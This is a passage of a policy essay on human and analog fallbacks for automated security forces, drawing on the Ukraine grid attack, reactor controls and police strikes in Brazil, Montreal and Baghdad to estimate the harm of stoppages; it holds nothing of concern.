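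The companies could still operate the breakers by hand. They took their control systems offline and sent staff to the substations, where they switched to manual mode and closed the breakers. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports that all services were restored within three to six hours. It also warns that utilities which rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems this way.

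The Ukrainians could operate their substations by hand because the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, as the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* recounts. Modernisation had added remote control without removing the old equipment. Engineers at a company that had replaced everything would have had no manual controls to use.

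The companies also had to keep working manually long after the blackout, because more than two months later they still could not operate the breakers remotely. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the blackout as minor for the country as a whole, since it was short and affected a small share of consumers. A force planning its own fallback should probably give more weight to the months of manual work, because people who can cover for machines overnight may not be able to do so for that long.

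### Sextants and field telephones

The US Navy gave up a fallback and later had to rebuild it. Sailors can find their position by measuring the angles of stars with a sextant, but satellite navigation is easier and far more accurate. The Navy began phasing out sextants and paper charts in 2000 (Michigan Public, 2016) and ended all fleet training in celestial navigation in 2006 (Los Angeles Times, 2015). Rear Admiral Michael White, its head of training, explained that young officers had to learn a complex electronic system and that "we don't have infinite training time available".

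The Navy resumed teaching celestial navigation to ships' navigators in 2011, according to KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*, and to Naval Academy students in 2015. Press reports gave the threat of cyberattack as the main reason, but *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own announcement, describes electrical faults and satellite malfunctions as more likely causes of a failure. A sextant helps in all these cases. Unlike a patch, which repairs one known flaw, a fallback can work even if nobody knows why the main system has failed.

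The Naval Academy's course included only three hours of celestial navigation. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* notes that even a skilled navigator may be several miles off, and quotes an estimate that learning to use a sextant could fill a year of classes. The Navy's Surface Warfare School gave officers 26 hours, including practice with the instrument, according to Ocean Navigator. An error of several miles is tolerable in mid-ocean but could run a ship aground near a coast. Celestial navigation with a sextant also cannot replace satellite guidance for missiles that need it.

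Both sides in Ukraine have gone back to wired telephones. The Jerusalem Post reports that Ukraine's 28th Brigade used field phones because Russian electronic warfare could not track or block them. Euromaidan Press' *Russian troops in Kharkiv resort to wired communication* (2024) describes small Russian assault groups that switched to wired communication after Ukrainian jamming cut off their radios, and calls it outdated and unreliable.

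Defenders who stay in their trenches can bury and repair a cable, but an assault group has to drag it forward under fire. When shells cut the cable, a commander can still send a runner, a soldier who carries messages on foot. Runners need no network, but they are slow and may be killed on the way. Little public information exists on how much either side relies on them. Neither a cable nor a runner can carry enough information to direct hundreds of drones.

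American planners expect similar disruption. Losey (2023), in *Military must train to fight when communications break down*, reports that Matt Farmer, an Army doctrine analyst, wants some operations decentralised so that units can act without perfect communications. For human units, this mostly means training officers to make decisions on their own. A machine needs more autonomy to act without a communications link, and that autonomy increases its damage potential in Scharre's sense.

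### Hard-wired controls in reactors

Since 1993, the policy of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been that a reactor with computerised safety systems also needs displays and manual controls in its main control room that are independent of the safety computers and differ from them in design. These backups are often hard-wired, because a flaw in the computers cannot spread along a wire that bypasses them. The Finnish reactor Olkiluoto 3, for example, has a hard-wired backup in addition to its digital protection system.

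Another reason to keep analog devices in power plants, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, is that a plant's computers may be connected to one another even if they have no outside connection, so an error in one can bring down others. Analog parts break too, but SBA Research's *Analog Fallbacks* (2022) argues that they tend to deteriorate slowly and visibly first, which gives staff time to replace them.

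However, a reactor needs a simpler fallback than a police force. Its operators have only a few things to do in an emergency, chiefly stopping the chain reaction and keeping the fuel cool, and they can do these from a panel of switches. A police force also needs trained people, because switches can't break up a fight or search a building.

### Giving up capability on purpose

Danzig proposed a general policy in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, a 2014 paper for the Center for a New American Security, whose summary appears in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*. He argues that digital systems weaken their users through the same features that make them useful. Concentrated data helps its owner, for example, but also lets a thief take everything at once. Since no defence can keep every attacker out, he wants governments to sacrifice some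 of the benefits in systems on which national security depends. He proposes to

- strip systems down so that they do less and have fewer vulnerabilities
- build in people and other parts that are not digital
- keep several different digital alternatives
- invest in systems that lose capability gradually instead of collapsing.

Danzig calls this a "strategy of abnegation". In a passage that ExecutiveGov quotes, he says critical systems should have cyber capabilities "no more extensive than required to perform their core mission". By this standard, a robot that guards a fence would need a camera and an alarm, but probably not face recognition or a permanent internet connection.

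A force stripped down under this policy performs worse on every day when nothing goes wrong, and an army might lose to an enemy that kept the extra features. Danzig accepts that somebody has to weigh lost performance against added security, and wants to train officials who understand both. He also observes that users generally buy less security than they could, because it costs money and is inconvenient. His slides for a 2015 talk, also titled *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, suggest building a Navy ship with fewer vulnerabilities as a model, which would at least show how much performance the design loses.

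Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has a more selective method called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. Its starting point, in Idaho National Laboratory's description, is that a skilled attacker who targets an organisation will get in. The engineers then work through four steps:

1. They decide which events the organisation must prevent above all. A power company might choose the loss of electricity to a large part of its customers for more than two days.
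2. They trace which systems and devices could bring that event about.
3. They plan the attack as an enemy would, including what the enemy would need to know.
4. They remove or block the digital path, often with a physical change.

IoT World Today's *Giving Low-Tech, Industrial-Grade Cyber Defense Its Due* describes an analog vibration sensor that triggers a protective mechanism when someone orders a machine to destroy itself. The sensor responds to the shaking, so it doesn't matter how the attacker got in.

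Engineers designing an armed drone fleet might want to prevent it from attacking their own country's capital. If the easiest way to cause such an attack were a malicious update to drones in a depot, they could fit each warhead with a metal pin that a soldier has to pull out before the warhead can arm. The update would still spread to every drone, but drones in the depot could not use their warheads. The pin would not protect against drones already in the air.

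The method can narrow a problem considerably. Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, describes a gas company with thousands of miles of pipeline, where the analysis identified a handful of compressor stations and digital devices that needed better protection. He also calls a first trial with Florida Power and Light a success. But this is the laboratory's own account, and no one appears to have independently measured how much damage the method has prevented. The method also depends on engineers anticipating the right disasters.

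### People who remember the old way

In 2002 the computers failed completely at Beth Israel, a Harvard teaching hospital. Staff kept it running with manual systems, and ACM Queue credits people old enough to be comfortable working without the network. Relying on such people is a poor long-term plan for a force that stops teaching manual work when it automates. If careers last 30 years and staff are evenly spread in age, a third of those who learned the work will have left after ten years and two thirds after 20, and the rest will be badly out of practice.

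The numbers are a further difficulty. Andy Bochman of Idaho National Laboratory told The CyberWire that automation can replace 100 hands-on workers with perhaps a handful. How many people a force would need for its fallback depends on what it wants them to cover. For a rough calculation, assume that

- the machines fill 1,000 posts around the clock, and one person could do the work of each post
- in an emergency people work 12-hour shifts six days a week, which is 72 of the week's 168 hours, so each post takes 168 / 72 = 2.33 people
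- 80% of the people called up can actually come
- someone out of practice gets through 70% as much work as someone in practice.

The number of trained people is then

people = share of tasks × 1,000 × 2.33 / (0.8 × skill)

where skill is 1 for people in practice and 0.7 for the others.

| Share of tasks covered | People needed, in practice | People needed, out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 146 | 208 |
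| 20% | 583 | 833 |
| 50% | 1,458 | 2,083 |
| 100% | 2,917 | 4,167 |

Before automation, filling these posts would have taken 4,200 staff working 40-hour weeks. If 5% of them kept their jobs, 210 would remain. They would be out of practice and could cover about 5% of the tasks, but only if none of them were needed to repair the machines by hand, as technicians were after the CrowdStrike update. Covering every task would take almost as many people as automation replaced.

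Part-time reservists make a partial fallback much cheaper. If 833 of them practised for two weeks a year, their training time would equal about 32 full-time jobs. But the calculation overstates how well people can replace machines, because some machine tasks, such as intercepting a large missile attack, are beyond any number of reservists with rifles.

In 2026 the US Army decided to end an experimental drone battalion. SlashGear's *America Drops Experimental Drone Battalion After Less Than A Year In Operation* (2026) reports that the 600 soldiers were to return to airborne infantry after an exercise that autumn, and that the Army had not publicly explained why. Homeland Security Newswire's *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* places the decision amid a change of leadership and a call by the new chief of staff, General Christopher LaNeve, to return to the "fundamentals of Soldiering".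 The Army has not said that it feared a fleet-wide failure, so the decision is not evidence that it is preserving traditional skills as a fallback.

### When the backup shares the cause

The Ukrainian engineers could close breakers by hand, but the attack on their phones and backup power made the work harder to coordinate. Geer warns in a later essay that dependence is transitive, so an organisation that relies on a supplier also relies on everything the supplier needs. A police force might store its old radios behind an electronic lock, or keep the only list of reservists' phone numbers on the server that has just failed.

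Even a few shared dependencies can make a good backup much less reliable. Suppose a fallback works nine times out of ten when its own equipment is intact. If its failures are independent of the machines' failures, it will also fail in 10% of machine failures. If half of all machine failures come from a power or network fault that also disables the fallback, that figure rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%. Better training for the reservists would barely reduce it, while a separate generator might halve it.

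Google (2024) advises companies to keep recovery instructions and communication tools that do not rely on the system they are restarting, and to look for circular dependencies, where two systems each need the other to start. SANS and E-ISAC also recommend alternative communications for essential services and regular rehearsals. Switching off the machines in one district for a day would be the most convincing rehearsal, because it would reveal forgotten dependencies and keep people in practice. It would also weaken that district's protection while the machines were off, so commanders will be tempted to rehearse on paper.

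Human fallback works best when the machines have stopped working. If someone else has taken control of them, the reservists must fight them or find a way to switch them off, and people who can do a patrol robot's job may have no chance against an armed robot.

### A ruler who needs people again

A dictator who automated his security forces to escape mutiny could keep armed people in reserve in case the machines fail, but he would then depend again on people who can refuse orders. Without that reserve, he would have no protection against a fleet-wide failure. This is an inference from how human forces behave, since no ruler has yet had a fully automated force.

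A leader who kept human soldiers in reserve would need them just when the stopped robots made him look likely to lose, and soldiers tend to avoid the losing side. They would also have less to fear from refusing orders, because the machines that might have punished them would be out of action.

Let f be the yearly chance that the machines fail when his opponents can exploit it, q the chance that the reserve then abandons him, and c the yearly chance that the reserve overthrows him while the machines are working. If any exploitable failure brings down a ruler without a reserve, his yearly risk is f. With a reserve it is roughly f × q + c, so keeping one makes him safer only if

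c < f × (1 − q)

With f at 5% and q at 50%, the ruler should keep the reserve if it poses a yearly coup risk below 2.5%. If better security cuts f to 1%, the limit falls to 0.5%. A ruler who trusts his software will therefore be inclined to dismiss his soldiers, which will leave him badly exposed if he is wrong about the software.

A human reserve restores only part of the restraint that a human army places on a ruler. While the machines work, he can ignore soldiers who refuse to shoot his subjects. Their refusal becomes decisive only if the machines fail during a crisis, although that possibility may lead him to treat the soldiers well.

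### A guard, foreign troops or more machines

The ruler might keep only a small elite guard, choose its members from his relatives or home region, and pay them lavishly. By the formula above, 200 well-practised guards could fill about 69 of the 1,000 posts. That might be enough to hold a palace and a television station for a day, but not a city. Even a small guard might overthrow him, since small groups of soldiers have overthrown governments before. In July 2023 the head of Niger's presidential guard, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, detained the president his men were supposed to protect and took power. Favouring the guard may also anger any other human forces the ruler has kept.

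Another option is to keep a larger reserve but lock away its weapons until the machines fail. This would make it harder for the reserve to stage a coup against the ruler in normal times, but it would also slow the reserve down in an emergency and give power to whoever held the keys. The soldiers would also lose their skill with weapons they rarely handled.

Foreign troops have fewer ties to the local population and may be more willing to fire on it. In March 2011, a Saudi-led force entered Bahrain to support the monarchy when protests threatened it. But a ruler who relies on foreign troops has to keep their government satisfied, and the troops can leave or be busy elsewhere, as Syria's allies were in 2024.

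A second machine force would avoid the risk of mutiny by soldiers. It would have to run on separate software, networks and power, and even then it might share some of the first force's flaws. If each force had to be able to do the whole job alone, the ruler would pay for nearly everything twice. He would also depend on a second group of engineers.

Keeping the second force switched off and disconnected would make it harder to attack. But its batteries would age, its software would go unpatched, and without regular exercises no one would know whether it worked until it was needed. If it ran every day instead, enemies could study it as they study the first force.

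An elected government has less reason to fear a human reserve if its soldiers would refuse only unlawful orders. It could then use the same people as a fallback and as a check on anyone who misused the machines. The benefit is smaller in a country with weak civilian control of the army, where the reservists might stage a coup once the machines stopped.

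## What happens to civilians when a security force stops working

A fallback takes time to arrive, and the harm from a stoppage depends largely on what people do in the meantime. No automated police force has ever stopped working, so the closest evidence comes from strikes by human officers. Strikes also help researchers measure how police affect crime. This is otherwise hard because cities often hire police in response to rising crime, but a pay dispute can take officers off the streets regardless of the crime rate.

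### Montreal in 1969

Montreal's police and firefighters walked out on 7 October 1969. Bank robbers were the first to take advantage. After dark, taxi drivers attacked the garage of a limousine company whose airport monopoly they resented, and crowds looted about a hundred shops downtown. Two people died: a provincial policeman at the garage and a burglar shot by a householder. The provincial government passed an emergency law ordering the police back to work, and soldiers arrived that night. The disorder lasted about 16 hours.

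Two deaths are too few to show whether the murder rate changed, and there seems to be no good statistical study of the strike. Mancha (2022) warns in *When the State steps down* that the older research on police strikes does not estimate what would have happened without the strikes.

### Espírito Santo in 2017

Each Brazilian state has a Military Police, which patrols the streets and answers emergency calls, and a separate Civil Police, which investigates crimes. Military Police officers are not allowed to strike, so in Espírito Santo, a state of about four million people, their wives and other relatives began blocking the barracks gates on 3 February 2017. The officers said they could not get out.

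*Greves policiais* (Bachett and Caruso, 2025) reconstructs the strike from press reports and interviews with residents. The daily counts come mostly from the civil police union, because the government published almost nothing. The state normally had about six killings a day. There were eight on Saturday 4 February, 17 on Sunday and 43 on Monday, followed by 17, 12 and 16 on the next three days. The six-day total was 113, compared with an expected total of about 36.

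Dolzan (2017) reports that the union's total had reached 149 by 15 February, which implies an average of six a day after the 9th. Killings therefore returned to their usual level after about a week, although the last barracks reopened only on 25 February. (Bachett and Caruso date the return to normal to 14 February, when five people died.) By then 3,000 federal troops were in the state, and officers had begun to return in small numbers.

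The worst day came after a delay. Patrols had largely stopped by Saturday, but middle-class life went on as usual until Sunday, and the state's security secretary said that crime had not risen. Bachett and Caruso argue that police deter crime mainly because people believe they will come when called, and that this belief takes time to fade. Videos of looting and shootings on social media helped to weaken it. On Monday shops, banks and health centres closed, and buses stopped running after attacks on them.

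The poor suffered most. Dolzan reports that 85 of the 149 victims were men from the outskirts of Greater Vitória, the area around the state capital. Soldiers concentrated on wealthier districts, where residents could also hire private guards. Elsewhere people organised their own patrols, or had to rely on militias and drug traffickers who already controlled the area. Residents also reported executions by a death squad, raising suspicions that police linked to the strike were involved.

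### Ceará in 2020

*What happens when the police go on strike?* (Aziani, 2022) is the best study of a single strike. The Military Police of Ceará, a violent state of nearly nine million people, went on strike from 19 February to 1 March 2020. Police associations claimed that 65% of officers took part. Allowing for up to 2,500 soldiers who replaced them, Aziani estimates that the police presence fell by about half.

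He fitted a statistical model to five years of weekly counts of killings, including their trend and seasonal pattern, and used it to forecast how many killings there would have been in each week of the strike if the police had kept working.

| Week | Killings forecast | Killings recorded |
|---|---|---|
| First week of the strike | 68 | 201 |
| Second week of the strike | 65 | 137 |
| Week after the strike | 69 | 72 |

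Killings in both weeks of the strike were far above the model's 99% forecast range. Over the two weeks, there were about 205 more killings than forecast. A second forecasting method gave an even larger increase, and a comparison with Alagoas, a nearby state whose police did not strike, also showed a large increase.

Killings fell almost as soon as the police returned on 2 March. Soldiers may have helped, since the armed forces' stay was extended to 6 March, according to LatinNews. The comparison with Alagoas suggests some extra violence continued for a month, perhaps because of revenge killings, but the forecasts show no clear sign of this extra violence.

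### Baghdad in April 2003

American troops reached the centre of Baghdad on 9 April 2003, and Saddam Hussein's police, army and security services disappeared from the streets. Looters stripped ministries, hospitals and the National Museum. The Americans guarded the oil ministry but mostly had no orders to stop looting elsewhere. In September, The New York Times reported that the city morgue, which had handled about 20 gunshot deaths a month before the war, received 389 in June and 518 in August. The looting died down within weeks, but the violence grew into an insurgency and then a civil war.

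Iraq in 2003 is the closest precedent for a tyrant's whole force vanishing at once, but it is a poor experiment because a foreign army had just invaded. Saddam had emptied his prisons in an amnesty six months earlier, the army's weapons stores were open, and in May the occupation authority dissolved what remained of the army. The morgue's prewar figures probably also omit many people the regime killed. No study seems to have separated the effect of losing the police from these other factors.

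### When less policing did no harm

New York's police cut back sharply on arrests and fines for minor offences after a gunman killed two officers in December 2014. Sullivan and O'Keeffe (2017) compared weekly police records from the slowdown, which lasted about seven weeks, with those from other years. Reports of major crimes such as burglary and serious assault fell by roughly 3 to 6%. Sullivan and O'Keeffe suggest that aggressive enforcement of minor rules may provoke serious crime. They found no sign that angry residents had stopped reporting crimes, which could also have explained the fall. Officers still answered emergency calls during the slowdown, so the study shows the effect of a change in police work and does not show what happens when police are absent.

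Aziani cites an older study by Pfuhl, which found that police strikes in 11 American cities had no effect on theft and similar crimes. Mancha found no clear effect on killings from 194 strikes by Brazil's Civil Police, who investigate crimes, but found that 29 strikes by the Military Police, who patrol the streets, raised killings by 45%. Losing investigators for a few weeks seems to matter much less than losing patrols.

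Residents have also kept order after a repressive force left. On 28 January 2011, during the uprising against President Hosni Mubarak, the police vanished from Cairo. Neighbours armed with sticks and kitchen knives set up checkpoints that night and guarded their streets for weeks. Tunisians had done the same two weeks earlier. In April 2011 the people of Cherán, a town in Mexico, drove out illegal loggers and the local police, whom they accused of protecting the loggers. They have run their own patrols since.

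These cases are encouraging, but nobody has counted how often such efforts fail. Egypt also had looting and mass prison escapes. Its official murder figures roughly tripled between 2010 and 2012, while the police were slow to resume normal work.

### What decides whether people get hurt

The effect on violence depends on how many police stop working. *Less Policing, More Violence* (Guerra, 2022) compared areas affected by two earlier police strikes with areas in neighbouring states. In Ceará in 2011–12, newspapers reported at least 70% fewer police on the streets, and murders rose by 147%. In Bahia in 2012, they reported at least 30% fewer, and murders rose by 77%. Robbery more than tripled in Ceará, but theft did not clearly change, perhaps because thieves who avoid being seen worry less about patrols.

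The kind of work that stops may matter more than the number of officers. Bachett and Caruso cite earlier research that found partial strikes tend to do less harm, especially if police keep answering emergency calls. This fits New York, where enforcement fell steeply but police still responded to calls for help.

Armed groups that are waiting for an opportunity make a stoppage more dangerous. Mancha explains this with a model of two gangs that share a drug market. A gang starts a war if

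p × V − L − s × K > Q

where p is its chance of winning, V the value of the whole market, L the cost of fighting, s the chance that the police intervene, K the extra loss if they do, and Q what the gang earns under the truce. Suppose V is 100, Q is 50, L is 5 and K is 20, and that the stronger gang has a 60% chance of winning. If the police are 50% likely to intervene, war is worth 60 − 5 − 10 = 45 and the truce holds. If a strike cuts that chance to 10%, war is worth 53 and the gang attacks. Its rival can work this out too and has a reason to strike first.

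When Ceará's police went on strike in 2020, two gangs were fighting over four of Fortaleza's 13 districts. The strike increased killings in those four districts by 56% of the usual number, beyond any change in the rest of the city. People with criminal records, whom Mancha treats as suspected gang members, accounted for about 70% of the increase. This is a crude way to identify gang members, since about half of the state's identified murder victims since 2014 had a criminal record.

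Mancha also found a smaller increase in the strike of 2011–12, when one gang dominated the state. The increase was smaller in number of deaths but similar in relative terms, at 147% by Guerra's estimate for the earlier strike and about 154% by Aziani's forecast for the later one, so a single dominant gang evidently gave little protection.

Replacement troops seem to help, but only partly. In Espírito Santo, killings fell from 43 to 17 on the day after soldiers began to arrive, though people had also stopped going out. In Ceará, deaths in the second week were twice the number forecast, despite the soldiers. Bachett and Caruso note that soldiers train for combat and are badly prepared for police work.

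| Case | What stopped | Who stepped in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1969 | City police and firefighters | Provincial police and soldiers, the same day | Two deaths and widespread looting |
| Espírito Santo, 2017 | Nearly all patrols | Soldiers, from the fourth day | Killings at seven times the normal rate on the worst day |
| Ceará, 2020 | About half of the police presence, allowing for soldiers | Soldiers, within days | Killings at 2.5 times the forecast |
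| Baghdad, 2003 | All the state's forces | Foreign troops with few orders to police | Mass looting and lasting violence |
| New York, 2014–15 | Enforcement of minor offences | Nobody needed to | Slightly fewer reports of major crime |
| Cairo, 2011 | Nearly all police | Residents and the army | Streets mostly guarded, but looting and a later rise in murders |

### How an automated force might differ

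Any comparison between these cases and a robot force is an inference, but more services would probably fail together in a robot force. Brazil's Civil Police could still investigate murders after the strikes, and Aziani lists fear of later arrest among the things that limit killing. If one system ran the patrols, the cameras and the emergency line, and it failed, a murder might go unrecorded and a victim would have nobody to call. Soldiers could not help much either if their own machines ran the same software.

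People might also notice a stoppage much faster. Espírito Santo had about two days of relative calm before most people understood that the police had gone. If a city's patrol robots all froze in the street, everyone could know within minutes, including looters, gangs and neighbours who wanted to organise a watch. The calm might last longer if the machines normally stayed in their depots.

A stoppage could end as abruptly as it began, because a repaired fleet might be back on patrol within an hour. Gangs that expected this would have less reason to start a war, since the police might return in the middle of it. But recovery would be slow if technicians had to visit every robot.

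Striking officers may also make disorder worse on purpose. Bachett and Caruso cite research which found that strikers often use public fear to bargain, and the death squads in Espírito Santo may have included police. Machines that break down by accident have no such motive, so an accidental stoppage may do less harm than these strikes did. But an attacker who planned the stoppage could well have armed men ready, and the harm would then be greater than in the strikes.

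### Evidence for each view

Someone who sees a shared flaw as a check on tyranny can argue that short stoppages did limited harm. Espírito Santo had about 13 extra killings a day in its worst six days, and Ceará about 17 a day during its strike. That is roughly three and two a day per million people, in places that were already very violent. If a one-day stoppage prevented a massacre like the one in Beijing in 1989, which killed hundreds, it would probably prevent far more deaths than it caused. The neighbourhood watches in Cairo and Tunis also suggest that people who have just lost a repressive police force can often protect themselves for a while.

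The Brazilian police strikes give more support to those who see a danger. Killings rose steeply, even though Brazil's police kill many people themselves and Aziani had considered it possible that their absence would reduce violence. The victims came disproportionately from poor districts, whose residents, in a dictatorship, may also have the most reason to want the regime gone. What happened in Baghdad suggests that removing a tyrant's forces can be disastrous if nobody is ready to replace them.

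Disorder can also make people want the old force back. On 7 February 2017, residents of Vitória gathered outside the police headquarters to demand that patrols resume, and the army had to keep them apart from the officers' families. A dictator whose robots restarted after two days of looting might be more popular than before. Many Egyptians believed in 2011 that their government had withdrawn the police to make people want them back, and a ruler with a robot force could withdraw it for the same purpose with a single command.
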